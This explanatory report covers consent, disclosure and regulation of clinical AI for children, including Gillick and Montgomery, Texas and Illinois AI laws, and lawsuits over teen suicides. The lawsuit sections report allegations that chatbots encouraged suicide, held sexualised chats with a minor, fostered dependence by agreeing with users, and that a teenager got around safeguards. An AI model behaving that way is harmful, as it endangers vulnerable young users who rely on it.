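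A separate rule, finalised in 2023, requires companies that sell certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its training data, outside validation and maintenance schedule. These disclosures could help a committee evaluate a product like the Deterioration Index from Epic, a large vendor of such software. Hundreds of hospitals use the index, but *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* found that Epic did not report the index's performance by age. According to HIT Consultant (2025), the rule does not cover tools that a hospital builds itself, so the Norfolk team would not have to disclose anything under it.

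A government proposal known as HTI-5 would "fully remove" these disclosures to reduce costs for developers and health care providers, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. In August 2026 it was still a proposal, so the 2023 rule remained in force. Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, argues in The Regulatory Review that officials have misunderstood who uses the disclosures. Craige says they are mainly for the people who buy and audit software, not for doctors at the bedside, and that removing them would force each hospital to investigate every product itself. This would be hardest for small hospitals, which have fewer staff to do it and fewer children on whom to test a product.

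### Should hospital models have their own regulator?

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan. A year earlier, Gottlieb had urged the FDA to exempt more decision software from review. Healthcare Dive noted at the time that he was a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of the health technology company Tempus AI.

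The case for separate rules is strong in paediatrics. Companies have little reason to develop products for small groups of sick children, and a hospital could hardly afford a full FDA submission each time it retrained a model for its own wards. The hospital also controls how staff respond to the model's predictions, which can matter as much as the algorithm.

One objection is that lighter rules before use require good monitoring afterwards. Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI, called monitoring at the FDA and in health systems "woefully insufficient" in PAIR Center's *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026). He was discussing a different proposal, but his criticism applies here too. A hospital that built a model also has a reason to judge it leniently, as the Norfolk team's choice of outcome suggests.

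It is also unclear which hospitals an academic exemption would cover. Nationwide Children's published its method and invited other hospitals to retrain the model on their own patients. A community hospital that did so might have 20 deterioration events a year and no data scientists. Exempting that hospital would protect a model that nobody there could evaluate, but without the exemption it might have to buy a commercial product designed for adults.

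Weissman and two colleagues suggest a different approach, based on the rules for clinical laboratories. Those rules require local expertise, checks on performance and external review, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. Outside organisations send laboratories samples with known contents and check their results. A reviewer could likewise send every hospital the same anonymised children's records, with known outcomes, and compare the alerts their models produce. This would give a small hospital far more test cases than its own wards could, but it would not test whether staff respond to alerts at night.

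## What families must be told, and who consents

Hospitals seldom ask families for permission before running a model that predicts deterioration, because the score alone does not affect the child. But someone has to agree to a recommendation to change treatment.

Suppose a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy still has a seizure most months. Software trained on other patients' records estimates her chance of a year without seizures at 35% on her current drug and 55% on lamotrigine, another common epilepsy drug. Her neurologist agrees and recommends the switch. Lamotrigine can cause a rare but dangerous skin reaction, which is more common in children than in adults, and switching takes weeks, during which her seizures might get worse. Only 4% of the patients in the training data were under 16.

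### Can she consent in England?

A 14-year-old can consent alone only if she is Gillick competent. The test comes from *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). In that case the House of Lords rejected Victoria Gillick's challenge to government guidance that let doctors, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent. Lord Fraser thought it "verging on the absurd" to suggest that a 15-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. Lord Scarman required the child to "understand fully what is proposed", and treated this as a question of fact about each child. For contraception, he expected a girl to understand the family, moral and emotional questions as well as the medical advice.

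The neurologist is proposing a change of drug. The girl has to understand why her present treatment is falling short, what the skin reaction looks like, why she can't skip doses, and what is likely to happen if she changes nothing. She doesn't need to know how the software calculates, just as patients agree to MRI scans without knowing the physics. If consent required explaining how the model works, most adults, and possibly the neurologist, couldn't give it either. But the girl should understand that the 55% is an estimate based mostly on older people.

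A judge is unlikely to require the girl to understand a fixed list of facts about AI before she can consent. In 2020 the High Court set out eight matters that a child would have to understand before consenting to puberty blockers, including the uncertainty of the evidence. The Court of Appeal overturned that decision the following year and left the assessment of competence to clinicians. The neurologist should also choose carefully which day to seek the girl's consent, because a recent seizure can leave a patient too tired or confused to weigh a decision.

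### What the neurologist has to disclose

English doctors once had to disclose only what a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed. The Supreme Court replaced that rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it, believing that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen left the baby with a catastrophic injury.

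Doctors must now take reasonable care to make the patient aware of *material risks* and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The judges refused to define materiality by a percentage. They also held that a doctor does not meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature.

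The judgment in *Montgomery* concerned an adult. Anand and Sinha (2026), in *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery*, apply its test to a reasonable parent or a Gillick-competent child. This is a natural extension, but the court did not decide that point.

On that reading, the neurologist must mention the skin reaction even though it is rare. If the girl swims competitively, the uncertain weeks of the changeover matter more to her than to most patients, because she could drown if she had a seizure in the water. The neurologist must also discuss reasonable alternatives, including staying on the present drug. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court later held that doctors decide which alternatives are reasonable, using professional judgement that other responsible doctors would support. The neurologist therefore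 doesn't have to offer the software's second choice as an alternative just because the software lists it.

### Is the use of AI itself a material risk?

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of consent for medical AI: consent to the treatment, disclosure of the AI's part in recommending it, and permission to process the patient's data. A signature for one does not cover the others.

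The AI's part in a recommendation is probably not a material risk by itself. *Montgomery* covers the risks of the treatment, and using software to choose lamotrigine does not make the drug more likely to cause a rash. Doctors also do not normally have to say which textbook or colleague influenced them.

The software's weaknesses can still be material. If the neurologist tells the girl that she has a 55% chance of a year without seizures, that figure comes from a model trained on very little data from people her age. A reasonable patient would want to know that before accepting a small risk of a dangerous side effect. The neurologist could avoid much of the problem by relying on published trials in teenagers and treating the software's figure as a prompt to look at them.

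Patients might care more about disagreement between doctor and software than about agreement. If the software had favoured the present drug and the neurologist had overruled it, many patients would want to know, particularly if the tool had a good record in children.

Even if the neurologist should have mentioned the software, a family seeking compensation would have to prove that not being told affected the decision. In *Montgomery* the obstetrician's evidence helped to prove this, because she had said the patient would have chosen a caesarean if warned. If the neurologist warned the girl about the skin reaction and would have recommended lamotrigine anyway, the family would struggle to show that knowing about the software would have changed her mind. They would have a better case if she accepted the risk because of the 55% figure and the neurologist knew it was unreliable at her age.

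### When the girl and her parents disagree

| The girl | Her parents | Position in England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent, agrees | Refuse | The neurologist can prescribe on her consent |
| Competent, refuses | Agree | Unsettled. A court can override her, but it is doubtful that her parents can |
| Competent, would rather not decide | Agree | The neurologist can rely on the parents' consent |
| Not competent, refuses | Agree | The parents can consent, but her objection counts in judging her best interests |

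Judges have disagreed for more than 30 years about the situation in the second row. In two cases in the early 1990s, Lord Donaldson said that a parent's consent is enough even when a competent child refuses. In the second, he compared consent to a "flak jacket" that protects the doctor from legal claims, and said the doctor needs only one. Mrs Justice Lieven disagreed in the High Court's *AB v CD & Ors* (2021), concluding that a parent cannot use the right to consent to "trump" the child's decision. But the parents and child in that case wanted the same thing, so she did not have to decide the point. Sir James Munby expressly left it open in another 2021 case, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old of treatment determinative?* explains.

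The courts' power to override a young person's refusal of treatment is clearer. 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) summarises an appeal by two teenage Jehovah's Witnesses, one with appendicitis and one with a torn spleen, who had refused blood. Both were competent, and the chance that either would need a transfusion was small. The Court of Appeal still upheld orders allowing doctors to give one in a crisis. It held that judges must weigh the preservation of life against personal autonomy, with no presumption in favour of the young person's choice.

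A child can be competent to consent to a treatment but not have the final say when she refuses it. Wheeler (2022) calls this a paradox in *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood*, a legal update for hospital staff. The difference comes from the consequences, since refusing a treatment requires no more understanding than accepting it. When a child consents, a doctor has already judged the treatment to be good for her, so both would have to be wrong for her to come to harm. A refusal can close off her future, and Munby saw the purpose of overriding it as preserving her chance to become an autonomous adult.

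This reasoning depends on the clinician having made an independent judgement. If the clinician approves whatever the software proposes, a child's consent is no longer backed by that judgement, and there is less reason to overrule her refusal.

For the girl with epilepsy, a court case would be out of proportion unless her seizures were putting her in serious danger. Her refusal leaves her on a drug that partly works, and she can change her mind next month. Her parents' consent would also achieve little if she would not swallow the tablets, since missed doses can bring on seizures. If a refusal is life-threatening, Bevan Brittan's *A predilection not a presumption* (2022) advises going to court urgently, because emergency powers are unlikely to cover a crisis that a competent child foresaw and refused treatment for.

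### The same girl in Texas

In Texas her competence would not usually matter. Parents have the right to consent to their child's medical care, and the state has no general mature-minor rule. A minor can consent alone if, for example, she is on active military duty, or if she is 16 or older, lives apart from her parents and manages her own money. Minors can also consent to some kinds of care, including treatment for reportable infectious diseases or drug addiction, and pregnancy care other than abortion. Relatives such as a grandparent can consent when the parents cannot be reached, and doctors can treat a child in a life-threatening emergency when no parent is present. None of these exceptions covers a planned change of epilepsy drug, so her parents decide and the neurologist seeks her assent.

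Texas informed consent law covers risks that could have influenced a reasonable person's decision. That would include the skin reaction, but the law does not clearly require the neurologist to mention software, whereas two laws passed in 2025 do.

Senate Bill 1188 took effect first, on 1 September 2025. It applies when a practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on "a diagnosis or course of treatment" based on the patient's medical record (Counsel Stack, *Texas Statutes § 183.005*). The girl's software fits that description, so the neurologist must disclose its use to the patient and review any records the AI creates. Fines range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, and repeat offenders can have their licences suspended or revoked, according to TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*.

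The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a health care provider to tell the patient or the patient's representative about the AI in plain language, no later than the date of first treatment. In an emergency, the notice can come later, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Families cannot sue under the Act. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the provider 60 days to correct a violation. After that, penalties start at $10,000 and can reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected.

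The two laws differ on who must be told when the patient is a child. TRAIGA lets the clinic notify either the patient or a representative, so telling the mother is enough and the girl may not be told. Senate Bill 1188 requires disclosure to "patients", which read literally means the girl. A careful neurologist would tell both. Pierce reports for the state's medical association, in *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*, that the same bill gives parents access to a child's electronic record, so they may find out anyway.

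Timing is a bigger weakness, because a clinic could satisfy TRAIGA with a sentence in the forms the mother signs at the first visit. If the software recommends lamotrigine eight months later, she will have had her notice but won't know about the recommendation, how accurate the software is in teenagers, or whether the neurologist agreed. TRAIGA's wording also comes from a rule about telling people they are interacting with AI, which suits a chatbot better than software only the doctor sees.

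California's law is narrower. Since 2025, it has required clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health and to explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. It would not require the neurologist to reveal the software's part in the decision.

### Does AI need its own consent?

Some legal scholars think ordinary consent to treatment already covers most uses of AI. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, I. Glenn Cohen (2020) concluded that American law, on its best reading, does not make doctors liable for failing to mention that AI informed a recommendation. Cohen allowed for exceptions, such as when the patient asks, when the AI heavily influences the decision, or when the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care. This approach keeps the consent conversation focused on what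 will happen to the patient.

Its weak point is the comparison with a colleague or a textbook. A neurologist knows roughly how far to trust a colleague, but may not know how well the software performs in 14-year-olds. Families also cannot tell when an exception applies. If the doctor approved the AI's advice in under a minute and never mentioned it, the mother cannot know that the AI had an outsized role.

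A middle position is that patients should be told about some tools and asked for consent to others. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, would base the decision on how much physical harm an error could cause and whether the patient could act on the information. Koliou and colleagues similarly see little need to tell each patient that software corrected the grammar of a leaflet, but would disclose an individual risk estimate or a ranking of treatments. They warn against both treating every piece of hidden software as a separate consent issue and treating an uncertain prediction as ordinary software.

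Deciding what to disclose by asking what a patient could do with the information works poorly for children, who can do very little with it. A child on a ward cannot opt out of a deterioration alert, so this test would count against telling the family about it, even though the alert may affect how quickly a doctor comes. Families may want to know how a hospital makes decisions about their child even when they can't change them. A general notice would meet that wish with little effort, provided nobody mistakes it for consent.

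Anand and Sinha ask for much more. They would tell families what the algorithm does, how accurate and autonomous it is, and where it fails. They would also make clear that a human professional remains responsible, and reopen the discussion when an update materially changes the risk or what the software can do. Their argument is strongest for software that is experimental, acts without a clinician or has not been tested on children, because the family then relies on the software rather than on a doctor's judgement of it.

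Asking for separate consent for every tool would take a great deal of time. If a clinic had 300 patients and its software changed materially four times a year, it would need 1,200 conversations a year, or 100 hours at five minutes each. Families might also learn to sign without listening. Separate consent may also add less than it seems to. Research on an experimental tool usually needs consent under existing rules. American courts have mostly held that doctors need not disclose off-label use, because a product's regulatory status is not in itself a medical risk.

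That last rule makes less sense for a trained model. When a label excludes children, often nobody has measured the model's error rate in them, which a parent would want to know. The best test of whether to ask for consent or just mention the software is whether a clinician judged the case independently and could have reached a different answer. If the neurologist reviewed the girl's history and the evidence in teenagers, a sentence about the software during the ordinary discussion is enough. If a clinic runs an autonomous eye exam on her outside its label, it should ask first and record the answer.

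### Can a family refuse the AI and still get care?

Anand and Sinha would have doctors tell families that they can decline the tool and still have access to usual care. This is good practice, but families have no general legal right to it. Lady Hale pointed out in *Montgomery* that a patient "cannot force her doctor to offer treatment" that the doctor considers inappropriate. The two Texas laws require disclosure but don't give anyone a right to opt out.

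Whether a family can refuse the software without changing the child's treatment depends on what the software does. A child's neurologist can choose an epilepsy drug without it, but has to ask the family before running it, because a doctor who has seen its answer cannot forget it. With automated insulin delivery, the algorithm is most of the treatment, so refusing it means going back to a conventional pump or injections.

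Families who choose usual care may also not receive it. A family that declines an autonomous eye exam can be referred to a specialist instead, but few of the young people referred in the Baltimore trial went within six months. To offer this choice honestly, a clinic should help the family book the appointment.

Ward monitoring is the hardest form of AI decision support to refuse. Removing one child from a sepsis alert could leave that child with less protection than the others, because nurses may have come to rely on the alert. Parents who object for the child's sake are entitled to an explanation and perhaps more frequent checks by hand. But the child would bear the consequences of their choice, so a hospital has more reason to resist than it would if an adult patient refused.

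### What parents, teenagers and other adults think

There is little research on families' views. Bryan Sisk and colleagues surveyed 804 parents for *Parental Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence-Driven Precision Medicine Technologies in Pediatric Healthcare* (2020). On a scale of 1 to 5, the parents' average openness to these technologies was 3.4. Parents who cared more about sharing in decisions were less open to AI. They may respond better to a doctor who explains the software and leaves room to disagree than to one who cites its accuracy.

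The evidence from young people comes mostly from interviews. Kelly Thai and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 10 to 17 for *Perspectives of Youths on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Research and Clinical Care* (2023). The participants were broadly positive about AI in medicine but wanted humans to guide its use. A sample this small can show what matters to some young people, but not how common their views are.

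A larger British experiment examined AI in a different role, explaining an operation to a patient. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) gave 376 people the same written conversation about gallbladder surgery. They told some that the patient had talked to an AI app, and others that the patient had talked to a junior doctor or the surgeon.

| Who held the conversation | Agreed that the consent was valid | Would be satisfied with the process |
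| --- | --- | --- |
| AI app | 87.6% | 59.5% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |

Most participants accepted that consent given through the app was valid, but far fewer liked it. They preferred consent taken by a person, even though in the story the patient using the app had two weeks to ask questions and the other patients had ten minutes on the morning of surgery.

The participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how justified the patient would be in suing over a complication. For the app, the median rating was 20 if it had mentioned the complication beforehand and 81 if it had not. For the surgeon, the medians were 10 and 75. Whether the patient had been told about the complication affected the ratings much more than whether the app or the surgeon was responsible for telling them.

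The participants were adults aged 19 to 60 who imagined consenting to their own surgery. The experiment did not test whether a parent deciding for a child would be more cautious, or whether a 14-year-old would be more willing to put an embarrassing question to an app than to a surgeon.

### Explaining the software at eight and at fifteen

Children and parents rarely need a technical explanation of the model. Sezgin and Boch would tell them whether AI contributed to the recommendation, what the AI is and is not for, how uncertain its output is, how the hospital protects their data, and that the clinician remains accountable and can overrule the AI.

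Much of that is still too abstract for a child of eight, who mainly wants to know what will happen. The doctor might say that a computer looked at information from lots of people with seizures and suggested a new medicine, that the doctor checked the idea and thinks it is a good one, and that computers and doctors can both make mistakes. The doctor should then explain what the tablets are like and ask the child to tell a grown-up straight away about any rash or odd feeling. The doctor should offer only real choices. If the child needs the medicine and the parents have already agreed to it, the doctor should not ask "Is that all right?", because nobody will act on a "no". The child can still choose whether to have a tablet to swallow or one that dissolves, or which parent gives it.

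A fifteen-year-old in England may be the person whose consent counts, so the explanation has to meet the *Montgomery* standard. In Texas the same conversation would support the patient's assent. The neurologist could give the software's estimate in whole numbers: of 100 people with similar records, about 55 would go a year without a seizure on the new drug and 35 on the old one. The neurologist should then explain that few of those people were teenagers, so the true figures for a fifteen-year-old could be quite different. The patient also needs to hear the neurologist's own opinion and the reasons for it, the danger of the skin reaction, the other options, and what would happen if they waited. The neurologist should spend part of the conversation alone with the patient, since a teenager may not mention alcohol, missed doses or contraception in front of their parents. Contraception matters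 because some contraceptive pills lower the level of lamotrigine in the blood.

The neurologist should then ask the patient to explain the decision back. Koliou and colleagues cite a review in which three of the spoken methods checked understanding this way or with a short test, and all three improved it. If a fifteen-year-old can say why the 55 might be wrong and what to do about a rash, that is better evidence of understanding than a signature.

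## Therapy for teenagers: Illinois's law and the chatbot lawsuits

In talking therapy the conversation is the treatment, so a program that can hold a conversation could replace the therapist rather than just advise them. The Illinois General Assembly tried to prevent this with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in force since 1 August 2025. The law lets therapists use AI for paperwork but not for treatment. According to a statement quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), it is meant to protect patients, including "vulnerable children", from unqualified AI products, and to protect therapists' jobs.

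### What a therapist may use AI for

The Act covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors and other licensed professionals. They may use AI for *administrative support*, such as scheduling and billing, and for *supplementary support*, such as keeping therapy notes or finding outside services for a client. The professional remains fully responsible for everything the system produces.

Under Illinois's law, AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". It may draft recommendations or a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves them. The law's broad definition of therapeutic communication includes offering empathy to a distressed client in a clinical setting.

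Suppose a 15-year-old girl sees a counsellor about anxiety, and the clinic has bought a program that can do all of the following:

| What the program does | Likely position under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Sends a reminder about Tuesday's appointment | Allowed, with no special consent |
| Transcribes the session and drafts the notes | Allowed with written consent |
| Uses the transcript to suggest a plan for returning to school | Allowed with written consent, if the counsellor reviews and approves the plan |
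| Flags that she sounds more hopeless than last week | Banned, even if the counsellor checks the result |
| Messages her at night to ask how she is coping | Banned |

The ban in the fourth row could do harm, because a counsellor might well want a second reader to catch signs of suicidal thinking and the Act makes no exception for this. The rule in the third row is weaker than it looks. The Act sets no minimum for what counts as a review, so a counsellor could approve a plan as quickly as the doctor in the insulin claim approved the new settings.

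Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000, depending partly on the degree of harm. The state's professional regulator investigates, holds a hearing and collects the penalty. The Act provides no compensation for the girl, who would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

The Illinois law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on AI do not seem to apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the definition would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

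### Who signs for a fifteen-year-old?

A therapist who records or transcribes a session needs written consent before using AI for supplementary support. The clinic must first explain in writing that it will use AI and for what specific purpose. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI does not count as consent, so the clinic can't rely on a sentence in its registration forms, as a clinic in Texas might.

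The Act requires consent from "the patient or the patient's legally authorized representative", but does not specify which of them should consent when the patient is a minor. An older Illinois statute, *Minors 12 years of age or older request to receive counseling services*, allows the girl to start outpatient counselling without her parents' consent. Because she is under 17, the statute at first limits her to eight 90-minute sessions. In most circumstances, the counsellor may not tell her parents about the sessions without her written consent.

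If she came on her own, the most natural reading of the two statutes is that she also signs the consent for the AI, because she is the patient and asking her mother to sign would reveal the counselling. A cautious lawyer might object that the older law lets her agree to counselling but not to a company recording it. The statutes don't resolve this question, but the counsellor can avoid it by taking notes by hand.

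By the eighth session, the counsellor has to decide whether seeking consent from the teenager's parents would be detrimental to her. If it would not, she needs their consent to continue. If she won't let the counsellor contact them, the counselling stops and her parents are not told. If contacting them would be detrimental, she can continue on her own written consent, and the counsellor reviews that decision every 60 days. The counsellor can make this exception only if, among other conditions, the teenager would otherwise reject the counselling and is mature enough to benefit from it.

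Once her parents are involved, either her signature or theirs seems to satisfy the Act. The counsellor would be wise to get both, because the girl may stop talking freely if her parents have agreed to a recording she doesn't want.

Even the permitted uses can compromise her privacy. An automated reminder sent to the family's shared phone number could reveal the counselling, and the clinic needs no special consent to send it. A transcript contains much more than a counsellor's usual notes, and if her parents ask to see her record, the counsellor can refuse only for "compelling reasons". The clinic should therefore consider deleting each transcript once the notes are finished, if its record-keeping duties allow.

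### Nevada, Utah and California

Nevada's law, Assembly Bill 406, took effect in July 2025 and resembles Illinois's. It bars companies from offering an AI system programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. The law also bars public schools from using AI to do the work of school counsellors and psychologists. This restriction may matter more to teenagers than the rules for clinics.

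Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, and limits the supplier's sale of users' health information and its advertising to them. A supplier gains a legal defence if it files a policy that explains, among other things, how licensed therapists helped to develop the product and how the supplier handles risks. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation. The girl could use an app in Utah that would be illegal in Illinois.

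Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The other, Senate Bill 243, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and must repeat that it is not human. Injured users can sue under Senate Bill 243 for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas the Illinois Act relies on a state agency for enforcement.

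The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app sold as AI therapy, had stopped accepting users in Illinois following the state's ban. Its makers complained that the law banned apps like theirs but not general-purpose chatbots. The complaint has some merit, because the law applies to anyone who provides or advertises therapy but exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. It is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot qualifies for that exemption, but its maker can at least argue that it never offered therapy.

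### Teenagers who use chatbots for support

Many teenagers use general-purpose chatbots for support. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and the figure was 22% among those aged 18 and over. Nearly 93% of the users found the advice helpful, though this does not show that their mental health improved. In England and Wales, about a quarter of the 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity, had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year.

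OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users, or 0.15%, discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The figure covers users of all ages.

These conversations have none of the protections the girl has in the clinic. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but a teenager can accept the terms alone. In Illinois, a counsellor could not count that kind of acceptance as consent, even for using an automated notetaker.

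### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the role-play app Character.AI. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him to take his own life and held sexualised conversations with him. In the complaint, she also cited characters on the app labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", some described as experts in cognitive behavioural therapy.

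Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In a motion quoted by the think tank AEI, the company argued that courts have consistently dismissed claims against media and technology companies over "allegedly harmful speech", including speech blamed for a minor's suicide. It also argued that the lawsuit would violate millions of users' right to receive protected speech. Google denied any role in Setzer's death, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

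In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused the death. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", but let the company assert its users' right to receive speech.

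Conway ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of product liability claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not claims about the ideas expressed in it. The claims against Google also survived, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model. Conway dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

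*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas, on the grounds that nobody can discuss what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. The objection is fair when the alleged defect is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, which is both a design choice and a matter of what it says. A missing age check is easier to separate from the app's ideas. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, but that argument was weakened a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

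The courts will probably never decide whether Garcia was right. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and similar suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes the agreement as "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, though other families can cite it.

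Character.AI had by then barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, which its chief executive attributed to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A child may have years left to sue, but a family suing over harm that predates the bankruptcy would probably have to compete with other creditors for the company's money.

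### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". It also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations, just as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to. The parents later also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards before releasing the model he used.

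OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025. It argued that he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and for self-harm, and had got around its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

The argument about the terms looks weak, because any company with a popular free product can foresee that teenagers will use it without asking their parents. OpenAI can argue that the 100 warnings show its safeguards worked repeatedly, while the parents can ask why the conversation continued after the software had detected the danger so often. A human therapist who noticed the danger even once would have had to assess it and might have had to break confidentiality.

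In February 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The order paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a judge to manage them. Grouping cases prevents contradictory rulings and spares families from repeating the same work, but it can delay a family whose case was further along.

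The original request to group the cases, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covered eight cases, only two of them about minors. The other minor was Amaurie Lacey, aged 17. The families who made the request say that ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users are design defects that foster dependence. This fits Conway's distinction because the families present harmful conversations as the result of a defective product.

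More families have sued since. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, aged 15. His father, who lives in Lebanon, told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. On 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

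Even a verdict for the Raines might show little about today's chatbots. Adam Raine used ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since withdrawn that model and added parental controls. The case could still decide whether a chatbot counts as a product in California and what its maker owes a teenager in distress.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, including to parents, about products that were harmful. The states say the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app were part of a false appearance of safety.

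Among other harms, the states allege that OpenAI's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. These claims, like those in the families' suits, are allegations. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

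A state that sues over misleading marketing does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. It can often win by showing that the company's statements were likely to mislead parents. Winning usually leads to a fine or a court order to change the product, which would not necessarily compensate any family. Nine state courts may also reach different conclusions about the same product.

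### Why most chatbots avoid the FDA

A chatbot is a medical device if its maker intends it to treat a condition such as depression, and the FDA judges that intent largely by the maker's claims. Congress has excluded software intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle from the definition, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. A company can therefore sell an app that "helps you feel calmer" without FDA review, but would probably need authorisation to sell the same software as a treatment for anxiety disorder. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices does not clearly cover chatbots sold for general conversation, because the companies that sell them make no health claims for them.

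The FDA's requirements favour companies that make vague claims about their chatbots. Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, closed its consumer app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. ChatGPT faced no such requirements, although far more teenagers use it.

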